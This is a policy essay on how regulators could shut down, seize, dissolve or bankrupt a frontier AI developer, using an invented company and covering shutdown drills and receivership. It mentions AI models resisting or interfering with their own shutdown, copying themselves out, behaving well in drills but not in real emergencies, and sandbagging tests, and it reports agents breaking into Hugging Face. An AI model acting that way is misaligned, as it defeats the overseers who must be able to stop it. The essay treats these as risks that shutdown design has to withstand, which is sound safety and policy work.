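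Developers have a fair reason to keep the details of their shutdown plans private. A published plan would help someone trying to steal the model, and it could end up in the next model's training data. Banks solve a milder version of this problem by filing a public part and a confidential part. Developers could do the same, but no American regulator currently has the power to demand the confidential part.

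OpenAI has shown that a developer can voluntarily halt some internal use of its models. On 7 August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was pausing internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet new security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. OpenAI chose the standards and decided which uses met them.

### A worked example

The following plan is for an invented company, Larkfield, and its numbers are illustrative. Larkfield has 3,000 staff. Its main model, L4, serves 60,000 businesses and 40 million individuals, and the company still sells an older model, L3. Inside the company, 20,000 agents powered by an unreleased model, L5, write code and run experiments. Larkfield rents chips at nine sites from three cloud companies.

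The plan starts with essential services. Larkfield identifies 400 business customers whose work could put people in danger if L4 disappeared without warning, such as a hospital group that uses it to check prescriptions and a firm that watches water utilities for hackers. For each one it records a contact who answers the phone at night, a replacement if there is one, and how long the switch would take. It finds that 320 could move to L3 within a day and 60 to a competitor's model within three days. The other 20 have no substitute and would have to do the work by hand, so Larkfield asks them to rehearse that.

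The next part of the plan is a register of every copy of the weights. There are 12 copies of L4: one at each of the nine sites, two backups and one with government testers. L3 has 11. L5 has 31, because Larkfield saves the model at intervals during training and has kept 30 earlier versions. Each of the 54 entries gives the location, the owner of the machine, the people who hold the decryption keys and the date of the last check. A separate list covers 300 smaller models that Larkfield trained on L4's answers, since they may have picked up the same dangerous ability.

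The timetable below is for shutting down L4 and L5 after a serious but stable safety problem, when a regulator's order or one of Larkfield's own alarms has triggered the plan.

| Time after the order | What Larkfield does | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 minutes | Blocks all copying of weights; cancels the internal agents' passwords and access keys | Log kept on a system Larkfield does not control |
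| 15 to 60 minutes | Stops all 20,000 internal agents | Count of running agents reaches zero |
| 1 to 3 hours | Saves and halts every training run; adds the saved files to the register | Activity falls on the training chips, as measured by the cloud companies |
| 3 to 8 hours | Stops customers' L4 agents, after letting them finish or undo tasks in progress | Test accounts can no longer start an agent |
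| 8 to 24 hours | Moves ordinary customers from L4 to L3, with notice | Test questions get answers from L3 only |
| 24 to 72 hours | Finishes moving essential customers; switches L4 off | Each essential customer confirms |
| By 96 hours | Lets an inspector in | Inspector compares running machines with the register |

The internal agents are shut down first because they can act without a person and work on the systems Larkfield needs for the rest of the shutdown. Cancelling their passwords before stopping them limits what an agent can do if it is running on a machine the engineers have overlooked. Training stops soon afterwards, since every extra hour could produce a stronger version of the model at fault. Customers' agents get several hours because a sudden stop could leave a payment half made or a database half changed. People who only ask L4 questions can keep their access longer, unless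 the danger comes from its answers.

That timetable would be far too slow if L5 had copied itself out of the company or was interfering with its own shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automated circuit breakers for accidental loss of control of an AI system. Larkfield's plan therefore includes an emergency version in which certain alarms automatically trigger the steps in the first two rows, and everything else, including service to essential customers, stops within an hour. Any one of four named people can order the emergency version, and the chief executive cannot reverse it for 24 hours.

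Larkfield needs 120 people to stay for 90 days: 40 engineers who run the computing systems, 25 security staff, 15 researchers who understand the training code, 20 people to help essential customers, and 20 in law, finance and communications. It cannot force them to stay, so it promises each a $500,000 bonus for staying, or $60 million in total. It also sets aside $360 million to run L3 for 90 days, $50 million to help customers move and $30 million for guards and outside inspectors. The full $500 million, which does not cover rent on the data centres, sits in an account that Larkfield can't draw on without the regulator's consent.

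The last part of the plan is a schedule of drills. Every week Larkfield stops a random 1% of its internal agents, and every month it stops all of them for an hour. Once a quarter it cuts off one of its nine sites. Once a year it moves all ordinary L4 customers to L3 on a pre-announced date, and the regulator can call one surprise drill a year. Larkfield reports the timings within ten days.

### How a regulator could grade it

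A shutdown plan's grade should depend more on tests than on how well the plan is written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave its reasoning for all 780 scores. A regulator could do the same for shutdown plans and add drill results, as in this invented report on Larkfield's first surprise drill.

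| Test | Standard | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop internal agents | All within 60 minutes | 19,700 stopped in 48 minutes; 300 that staff had started from a contractor's account kept running | Deficiency |
| Register of weights | No unlisted copies at two sites chosen at random | One unlisted copy of L4 on a test server | Deficiency |
| Reach essential customers at night | At least 95% | 388 of 400 (97%) | Pass |
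| Reach key staff within 30 minutes | At least 90% | 101 of 120 (84%) | Shortcoming |
| Move ordinary customers to L3 | Within 24 hours | 26 hours | Shortcoming |
| Cash | $500 million | $500 million | Pass |

Larkfield did most things well, but a single forgotten copy of L4 or a few hundred stray agents could defeat the entire shutdown. Either failure should therefore be enough to fail the plan, whereas an averaged score would hide both.

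The penalties could follow section 165(d), with shorter deadlines. Larkfield might have 30 days to fix the deficiencies and repeat the drill. If it failed again, it could not start a training run larger than its last one. After six months, the regulator could order it to stop using L5. Banks get two years before regulators can force a sale, which is enough time for several generations of models. A forced sale would also be the wrong final penalty for a developer, because the buyer would acquire the dangerous model along with the business.

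As a further incentive, Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and others file "if-then" plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the filings and point out gaps. Companies could also post bonds that they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. A bond would help Larkfield if its chief executive had a good plan but decided that a particular alarm didn't count, a problem that drills cannot detect.

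Comparing the filings can reveal problems that are not apparent from any single plan. If Larkfield and two competitors all planned to send their essential customers to the same fourth company, for example, that company might not have enough chips to serve them all.

Under an existing California law, SB 53, a developer that put its shutdown plan in its published safety framework would have to follow that plan, so it could become binding without a new agency. But nobody can make a developer include one, and the fine for ignoring the plan would be small.

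### What would make the plan fail

Larkfield's shutdown plan would achieve little if somebody had already stolen L4, so anyone grading the plan would also need to look at the company's security record.

The shutdown could also depend on L5 itself. If L5's agents maintain the software that stops them, a faulty or hostile model could disable it, and stopping even a harmless one would leave the engineers without their usual tools halfway through. Larkfield should be able to carry out the first three rows of the timetable with older software that no current model can alter, and its staff should practice this in drills without AI help.

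L3 may not be a safe fallback. It comes from the same company and probably shares much of L4's training data and many of its safeguards, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on the other. Mehta makes the same point about rival companies, whose models may share methods, suppliers and staff. If the flaw affected the whole industry, essential customers would have no safe model to switch to, and regulators would again face the problem Zhang describes, with a plan for one firm in a crisis that involved all of them.

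Drills also have a weakness that bank regulators never had to consider, because a model that can tell a drill from an emergency might cooperate with every drill and resist a real shutdown. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised as tests. Larkfield can make drills and real shutdowns harder to tell apart by using the same commands, passwords and staff for both, and by stopping agents so often in ordinary work that a stop gives them no clue about the reason.

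## Taking control of a developer, or dissolving it

A shutdown plan does little good if the developer refuses to carry it out. When a bank defies its regulators, they can put someone else in charge. No American law gives officials that power over an AI developer, but officials and courts have it over several other kinds of company and can sometimes use it on the basis of dangerous conduct alone.

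### Takeovers outside banking

Nursing homes offer the most experience with such powers. American homes that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health programmes, must meet federal safety rules. The most serious finding an inspector can make is "immediate jeopardy" to residents. Under the rules published by the government's printer, GPO (2010), officials can then either end the home's agreement with the programmes within 23 days, which cuts off the money, or appoint a temporary manager. The home can appeal against the finding but not the choice of remedy.

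The manager can hire, dismiss and reassign staff, spend the home's money and change its procedures (*Temporary management*, Chan Robles' copy of the rule). The home must pay the manager's salary. If it won't pay or hand over control, it loses its agreement (*Temporary management*, FindLaw). Few homes could survive that, so officials can take one over without sending in the police.

States can also act through their own courts. In 2014 Minnesota took over a nursing home where residents were smoking unsafely and coming and going without staff noticing. MPR News' *State takes over nursing home said to endanger patients* (2014) reported that a non-profit would manage it and that state law capped the takeover at 18 months. In January 2023 an Iowa court put a temporary manager in charge of six homes. According to the Iowa Department of Inspections and Appeals (2023), the manager would stay until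 all 263 residents had moved somewhere of their choosing, so the takeover was meant to close the homes safely.

A new manager can apparently fix a care home quickly, but the improvements may not last after the manager leaves. In Vermont, the state's lawyer said a group of senior care homes had become "very stable" under state control, with the bills paid, according to VTDigger's *Judge appoints permanent receiver to manage troubled senior care facilities* (2019). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at ten homes that had returned to compliance under temporary managers. Nine were still in Medicare and Medicaid in August 2009, but five still had problems, and in two cases the state imposed a manager of its own within two years (I Advance Senior Care's *‘Temporary management’ imposed on inadequate facilities*).

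Unlike a rich AI developer, these homes also tended to be short of money. The Minnesota home appeared to be losing nurses because it hadn't paid them, and the Vermont company was behind on payments to its suppliers.

Under section 24 of the Water Industry Act 1991, the High Court can put an English water company into special administration if the government applies, or if the regulator, Ofwat, applies with the government's consent. The grounds include insolvency and a breach of the company's main duties (supplying water and draining sewage) serious enough to make it unfit to keep its appointment. An administrator then runs the company in place of its directors until a new owner can take over the service.

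No government used this power between privatisation in 1989 and the end of 2025. In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames Water £122.7 million over sewage failures and improper dividends, yet ministers prepared for special administration only in case the company ran out of money. A similar scheme for energy suppliers has been used once, when administrators took over Bulb in November 2021 and kept about 1.5 million households connected until Octopus Energy bought the business in December 2022. But Bulb had failed financially, so the case doesn't show how the misconduct ground would work.

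The best example of a takeover of a company that still had strong sales comes from American fraud law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can ask a federal judge to appoint a receiver without warning the company first. In August 2015 a judge in Arizona granted such a request against Vemma, which sold energy drinks through a network of distributors and had been taking in more than $200 million a year. The FTC alleged that it was a pyramid scheme. The receiver took over Vemma's premises, accounts and records, and normal business stopped. About four weeks later, after hearing from both sides, the judge returned the company to its owner, banned the suspect sales methods and kept the receiver on as a monitor. Vemma settled the case in 2016.

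Vemma shows that a court can seize a working company overnight because of its conduct and then give it back. But seizing it first meant that the company lost a month's trade before a judge had heard its full defence.

### A receivership, step by step

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer that sells L3 and L4 and uses the unreleased L5 internally, ignores a final order to stop using L5 and locks the inspectors out. Suppose also that Congress has made either act a ground for receivership.

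A court should appoint a receiver for Larkfield in about a day, without notifying the company beforehand. Florida's nursing-home statute requires officials to notify the owner and gives the court five days to hold a hearing. That is reasonable for a nursing home, but five days is ample time to copy a model. The FTC's method suits Larkfield better. A judge reads a sealed petition, appoints the receiver for perhaps two weeks, and hears Larkfield's side before extending the order.

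Receivers in fraud cases usually begin by changing the locks and cutting off remote access to the computers. Larkfield runs on computers owned by three cloud companies, so the receiver should serve the order on those companies before anyone walks into the head office. The companies then hand over the master accounts and block large transfers of data out of their buildings. Next, the receiver takes the keys that decrypt the weights and cancels the passwords of Larkfield's internal AI agents. The managers find out only after that. Any other sequence would leave time in which an angry employee, or L5 itself, could copy the model.

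The receiver should let Larkfield's security engineers keep their access, because they need it to prevent theft, and the takeover would give thieves a good opportunity. A sensible rule is that nobody, including the receiver, can open the weights without a second person's approval.

Next, the receiver freezes training, using the method in Larkfield's own shutdown plan. The receiver also blocks any new version of a model from going live and turns off the automatic deletion of logs, because the court will need them. Freezing training early makes sense even if the case against Larkfield turns out to be weak, because engineers can restart a run from the saved file, and the main losses are time and the rent on idle chips.

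Deciding what to keep serving is much harder. L5 stops altogether because the order was about L5. L3 can probably continue. Whether L4 continues depends on whether it shares L5's fault, who would be hurt without it, and whether enough staff remain to watch for misuse. Staffing could change within days if people resign, so the receiver would have to keep reviewing the decision. The receiver could apply Iowa's approach to L4, keeping it running for the customers who depend on it only until they have an alternative.

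The receiver then has to give Larkfield back, sell it or close it. Returning it makes sense if outside testers confirm the repairs and the managers who defied the order have gone. The experience of nursing homes suggests a monitor should stay on afterwards. A sale would suit a company with sound products but bad owners. However, most buyers with enough money would be Larkfield's competitors, so the receiver should leave L5 out of any deal.

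Control of the developer has to end soon, however it ends. Minnesota's 18-month limit would be far too long for Larkfield, whose models would be obsolete by then. A limit of about six months would be better, with a judge's approval required for any extension.

### Who could run it?

Nobody has ever run a seized AI developer. When Minnesota took over a nursing home with 31 residents in 2021, the state health department appointed a professional management company as its agent (*MDH takes control of Minneapolis nursing home to ensure residents’ safety*, 2021). Such companies exist because there are thousands of nursing homes. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers, and most of the people who have managed one own shares in it or work for a rival, so a government could struggle to find an experienced manager without a conflict of interest.

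Federal rules for temporary managers of nursing homes require relevant experience and a clean disciplinary record, and bar people with certain financial interests. For AI developers, the requirements on experience and financial interests are hard to meet together. Insolvency firms could handle the payroll and contracts but don't know how to check a model for hidden behavior. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not run a company. Cloud companies could keep the servers running, but they invest in AI developers and compete with them.

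The most workable answer is probably a small team chosen in advance, with an experienced receiver who answers to the court and a technical deputy who can veto anything involving the model weights. The deputy might be a former laboratory executive who has sold any shares, or a scientist from one of the national laboratories, whose staff are used to guarding dangerous knowledge. The team's members could take part in developers' shutdown drills, so that they had at least seen the systems before having to run them.

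### Staff who resign

A receiver can dismiss employees but can't make them stay. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had the job back within five days.

The fullest account of this problem comes from the debate over nationalising AI companies. That debate took off in February 2026, when the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. Shortly afterwards, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, described what might happen if the government kept pushing. In this hypothetical scenario, Anthropic gives in and retrains a model as ordered, but the work takes twice as long as usual.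 Three or four senior researchers leave, then investors lose confidence, and then customers do too. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario is guesswork, but the observations behind it come from experience. Nobody has a reliable method for training a frontier model, so a laboratory depends on its team's unwritten skill, and results often surprise the people who produced them. California law lets researchers move to a competitor at any time, and many are already too rich for a bonus to keep them. Money alone does not rebuild a team either. Meta hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up when the essay was written.

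China's government has far more power over its companies but seems to face the same difficulty. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing power.

This argument, however, concerns governments that want a developer to stay ahead of its competitors. A receiver appointed over a safety breach has a more modest job, and the public is no less protected if Larkfield's researchers work shorter hours and its next model arrives a year late. The receiver needs to keep only the 120 people already promised retention bonuses in Larkfield's shutdown plan. Unpaid wages were part of the trouble at the Minnesota nursing home, but a receiver in control of Larkfield's bank account could pay its staff.

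Researchers who leave in anger could still do harm by taking their methods to a laboratory with weaker rules, or by starting one. (Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who left over safety.) Confidentiality agreements would limit what they could pass on, but nobody can police their use of what they remember about which experiments failed.

The essay also points out that the staff's power may not last, because developers that automate their own research depend on fewer people. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. Automation could, however, make a safety receiver's job harder. If Larkfield's agents do most of its engineering, freezing them removes most of the workforce on the first day.

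### When the developer is part of a larger group

Taking over all of Google or Meta because of one model would be grossly disproportionate. Taking over only either company's AI laboratory would be difficult, because the laboratory shares staff, chips, code and security systems with the rest of the company, and its models run inside products that billions of people use.

A company's legal structure matters when a court takes control of it. The Iowa District Court's (2023) order for a nursing home in Humboldt named a company set up for that home, so the judge could appoint a receiver without affecting the owner's other businesses. A laboratory inside a technology group has no such clear boundary, but regulators could ask for one in advance. Since 2019 Britain has made its largest banks keep everyday banking in a separate company from investment banking. A similar rule could put the model weights,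 the training systems and the people who control them into one subsidiary that could run on its own for a few months.

That would be expensive, and the groups would fight it. It may also be less necessary than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic. A group with a large business outside AI has much more to lose from defying a court, and it could replace its AI lab's managers itself. For Google or Meta, a stop order with heavy daily fines on the parent company, plus an independent monitor, would probably achieve most of what a receiver could.

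### Handing the danger to the government

The hardest objection to seizure is that a receiver who takes over Larkfield also takes over L5. If L5 is dangerous because it can break into almost any computer, an official now controls a tool that intelligence agencies would want. The February dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A government in such a dispute could use a claimed safety violation as a pretext for seizing the developer.

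A receivership law could reduce the temptation by forbidding the receiver to use, retrain or copy the models except for testing and repair, and by forbidding transfers to other agencies. It could also require regular reports to the judge. These rules work only if somebody enforces them against the government, which is another reason for a court to appoint the receiver.

Outright nationalisation would have no such limits. The Cairo Review calls it unlikely except in a crisis, because a direct takeover would raise compensation, antitrust and constitutional questions that nobody could settle quickly. It predicts that control will arrive in stages, first through compulsory reporting, then official permission for some releases, then classified work inside the companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn nevertheless mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence,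 and in June President Trump discussed public ownership stakes in leading laboratories. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, made the first serious attempt to write seizure into AI law. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) offered Congress a complete bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would create a new agency, require permits for advanced AI, monitor hardware, and grant emergency powers. The center invited members of Congress to borrow whichever parts they liked.

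The emergency section, as summarised by the blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, would let the President declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. It could last up to a year, and anything longer would need Congress. During that time the government could:

- suspend permits and stop work on frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium.

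A final clause would let officials take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that they thought necessary to address an imminent major risk. Anyone who knowingly defied an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

This goes well beyond the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026, which would leave the weights with the company. But it has odd gaps as a way of dealing with a developer that breaks safety rules. The trigger is a national emergency, so a single company's misconduct would not be enough unless it created one. The summary lists no power to replace a company's managers, though the final clause might allow it. The President would decide, and the summary doesn't mention a judge.

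thezvi disliked states of emergency but defended the section anyway, on the ground that a President facing a truly dangerous AI system would act with or without a law, and that it is better to have the power written down. That is a good argument for having an emergency power. It is a weaker one for a list this long, since a short list would also be written down.

The Center for AI Policy's more cautious second proposal (2025) exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and added procedures for compensating innocent parties after an emergency intervention.

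### Conservatorship or closure?

Both forms of control put an official in charge, but they suit different faults.

| | Conservatorship | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Repair the company and return it | End the company |
| Staff | Many must stay, and must trust that there is a future | A small team stays for a few months |
| Customers | Keep their service | Need time to move |
| Weights | Remain in use, under official control | Need a permanent keeper, or someone to erase them |
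| If the order was a mistake | The owners get back a weaker company | Nobody can undo it |

If the managers are at fault, as when executives hide test results, conservatorship is better than dissolution because replacing them solves the problem and the company keeps the knowledge needed for repairs. If the problem is limited to one model, a stop order may be enough. Dissolution makes sense when the company cannot operate safely under any management, or when its owners would return to the same conduct.

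Conservatorship poses a particular danger in AI because an official whose job is to preserve the company will want revenue, and the most dangerous model may also earn the most. The conservatorship order should therefore say that safety comes first even if the company loses value.

### Revoking a company's charter

American corporations get their charters from states, which can ask a court to revoke them. In Delaware, where most large companies incorporate, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, and the court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the business. California's attorney general can sue to dissolve a California corporation that has seriously broken the laws governing corporations or fraudulently abused its privileges.

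Courts treat dissolution as a last resort. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, alleging that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit. In 2022 a judge dismissed the request for dissolution but let the rest of the case proceed, finding that the alleged misconduct did not cause the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty". The case for dissolution would be stronger against a developer that released a model knowing it could help someone build a biological weapon, but a late incident report would fall far short of justifying it.

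Even a successful suit might not make anyone safer. Dissolving Larkfield would leave its weights among the assets for the trustees to sell or distribute, and its founders could immediately start a new company with the same staff. Dissolution would also be slow, and a company that expected a suit could try to move to a friendlier state, as SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Dissolution would make sense only at the end of a receivership, once someone had secured the weights.

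State attorneys general have had more success bargaining with OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its plan to restructure its business to raise money more easily. On 28 October 2025 both let the plan go ahead on conditions.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the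 company's board meetings but can't sit on that board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

These terms created a power to stop a leading developer's models without any new law. But OpenAI's own people hold that power, and they can only act on what they know. The committee was in place in 2026, but it could not act on the Hugging Face break-in until OpenAI's engineers had understood it. Other attorneys general can't easily copy the agreement, because Anthropic and Google were never charities and don't need a state's consent to restructure.

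## Bankruptcy, customers and the cost of closing a developer

A stop order on a developer's main model can end most of the developer's income while it still has to pay rent, wages and debts. If a US developer ran out of money, it would probably end up in an ordinary bankruptcy court, because the FDIC can take over only banks and certain other financial firms. Bankruptcy judges oversee the repayment of debts, and the law gives them little reason to consider whether a model is dangerous.

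### Two kinds of bankruptcy

The federal Bankruptcy Code gives a company two main options. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it negotiates a plan to repay some of what it owes, or sells itself as a working business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee closes it, sells what it owns and divides the money among creditors in a fixed order.

A company in Chapter 11 usually keeps its managers, so the people who broke the rules would usually still be in charge of a developer halted over safety. A judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement. Hiding test results from a regulator might qualify, but somebody would have to prove it.

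In both chapters, whatever the company owns when it files goes into a pool called the estate. It can be hard to say what an AI company owns. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that an AI company's products may combine its own code and data with licensed software, other companies' data and rented cloud services. Bankruptcy does not enlarge the company's rights to any of these.

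A company in bankruptcy can generally keep a contract, cancel it, or transfer it to a buyer, even if the contract forbids the transfer. The main exception for AI is a non-exclusive licence, such as permission to train on a publisher's archive, which a company often cannot transfer without the owner's consent. Under rulings by the federal appeals courts that cover Delaware and California, a company in that position cannot keep the licence without that consent either, even if it has no plan to sell. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation based in California, so a publisher might be able to obstruct its rescue.

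If a bankrupt developer cancels a customer's contract, the customer gets a claim for damages but loses the service. Customers of a hosted model have no copy they can keep using. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues examine bankrupt companies that depend on somebody else's model. They deliberately leave out companies that build and host their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

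### Stop orders survive, but fines lose force

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay immediately stops creditors from suing it, seizing its property or collecting old debts. Suppliers generally have to honour their contracts while the company decides which to keep, as long as it pays for what it uses after filing. A cloud company owed billions could not cut off a developer's access to chips just because of those unpaid bills.

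The stay has an exception for government agencies enforcing safety and other regulatory laws. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to repair land it had mined, even though the work would use up money that creditors wanted. On that reasoning, a stop order against an AI developer should remain enforceable after the developer files for bankruptcy.

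However, the exception does not let an agency collect money. A regulator can ask a court to set the size of a fine but must then wait for payment with the other creditors, and in Chapter 7 a fine for past misconduct generally ranks behind ordinary debts. This matters because the EU's AI Act and most of the American bills rely heavily on fines. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would not deter a company that already can't pay its bills. Once a developer is insolvent, a court order is much stronger than a fine if its managers can be personally punished for contempt.

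### Builder.ai

The closest thing to a test so far is Builder.ai, a British start-up that sold an AI-assisted app-building service. Investors once valued it at about $1.5 billion. In May 2025 its chief executive said that a lender, Viola Credit, had seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Viola had lent it $50 million the year before. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reported that Builder.ai had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%, which contributed to the seizure. Its parent filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in early June with more than $50 million in liabilities, according to Zigterman's *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (2025).

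The Builder.ai case settled almost nothing about AI assets. Morgan Lewis notes that it was mostly about alleged fraud and business failure, and Chafetz and colleagues mention allegations that human programmers did work the company attributed to AI. But the case did show how quickly a lender can act. The stay protects a company only once it files for bankruptcy, and by then most of Builder.ai's cash had gone. If a frontier developer's lenders had similar rights, the money for guarding its weights could disappear before a judge or regulator was involved.

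### Selling to the highest bidder

Bankrupt companies often raise money by selling assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets the buyer take them free of most old debts and claims. The judge checks that the sale makes business sense, that creditors had notice and that the buyer acted in good faith, and normally approves the "highest or otherwise best" bid. That standard leaves some room to prefer a lower bid, and a regulator can object in court. But whoever runs the sale has a duty to the creditors, who would lose money if the court refused a higher bid from a careless buyer.

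Other officials examine some buyers. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese-owned company Wanxiang won the auction with a bid of about $257 million. The US committee that reviews foreign investment approved the sale in early 2013, after A123 arranged to sell its military work separately to an American firm. Antitrust agencies could also object if a large competitor tried to buy a failed AI developer.

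An American buyer with a small market share and poor security might pass both checks. It might not even count as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, which defines one as a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to, because a company that buys finished weights has done neither. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns that a failed developer's staff and assets could end up with less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors.

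When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that its privacy policy doesn't allow, the court generally has to appoint an independent ombudsman to report on the sale. A judge appointed one in 2025 after 23andMe, which held genetic data on about 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy. Congress could require a similar report whenever a frontier model is for sale. Requiring the safety regulator's consent would be stronger, because an ombudsman can only advise.

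### Could a trustee walk away from a dangerous model?

Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden to the estate or worth very little to it. A model under a permanent stop order could be both, because it costs money to guard and nobody is allowed to use it.

The Supreme Court limited this freedom in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, went bankrupt in 1981 with oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, at sites in New Jersey and New York. The New York site held more than 70,000 gallons of this oil in leaking containers. The trustee could not sell the site because its mortgages exceeded its value, and instead abandoned it, dismissing the guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York then cleaned up most of the site for about $2.5 million.

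The Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". The majority added in a footnote that this exception was narrow and did not cover speculative future harm. Lower courts have often applied it narrowly. In 1988, for example, a federal appeals court let a trustee abandon a contaminated fertiliser plant that posed no serious danger to the public, when the estate had no money available for a clean-up.

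There is a good argument for applying the ruling to AI. If a trustee stopped paying for security, the weights would be left exposed, as Quanta's tanks were, and outsiders would again suffer the harm. SB 53 may also be a suitable state law, since it makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights.

It is hard to show that an AI model poses an identified hazard. Inspectors could measure the PCBs in Quanta's oil, but in June 2026 Anthropic and the Commerce Department could not agree whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious. A bankruptcy judge would be no better placed to decide, but could rely on the written findings in a stop order if a regulator had already issued one. So *Midlantic* could plausibly cover a model that a regulator has found dangerous, but probably not one that has only raised concerns.

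Even then, it would restrict only abandonment. A trustee could still try to sell the model, and an estate with no cash could not pay the guards even if the court ordered it to.

### How far the losses would spread

Anthropic's filings show how much a developer can owe. In early November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment on 10 November raised the commitments to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September, and Anthropic projected that $451.6 billion would come due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

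At those rates, the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October would last perhaps a year and a half without revenue, compared with five years at its spring 2026 rate of spending. It has since offered about 956 million new shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so it should have considerably more cash now.

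The bill is also less rigid than it looks. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). In bankruptcy, Anthropic could cancel many of the other contracts. The Code limits what the landlord of a building can claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. Suppose a data centre's lease has 15 years left at $1 billion a year. On the usual reading, the landlord could claim about $2.25 billion of the $15 billion it expected, and would probably receive only part of that. (The limit would not apply to a contract for cloud services.)

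Landlords and suppliers may have borrowed against those payments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Three of Anthropic's main compute suppliers, for example, are also its shareholders. The report also warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

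These figures fit a collapse of the whole AI boom better than the closure of one unsafe company. If a regulator closed Anthropic while demand for AI was strong, its customers would move to competitors. Those competitors would need more chips, and landlords could rent them the data centres Anthropic had left empty. The losses would be much worse if the closure came during a slump or if investors thought other developers would be closed next.

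### Should AI suppliers count as critical services?

Customers could suffer more than lenders. The Bank of England says that reliance on common technologies and providers is tying financial firms more closely together. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, with general-purpose models such as chatbots accounting for about a sixth of the uses. No single firm can see how many others rely on the same supplier. The trade body UK Finance points out that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, and a stop order on a popular model would cause such a shutdown.

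In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and three regulators then jointly oversee it. Oversight of the first four began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. No stand-alone AI developer is on the list.

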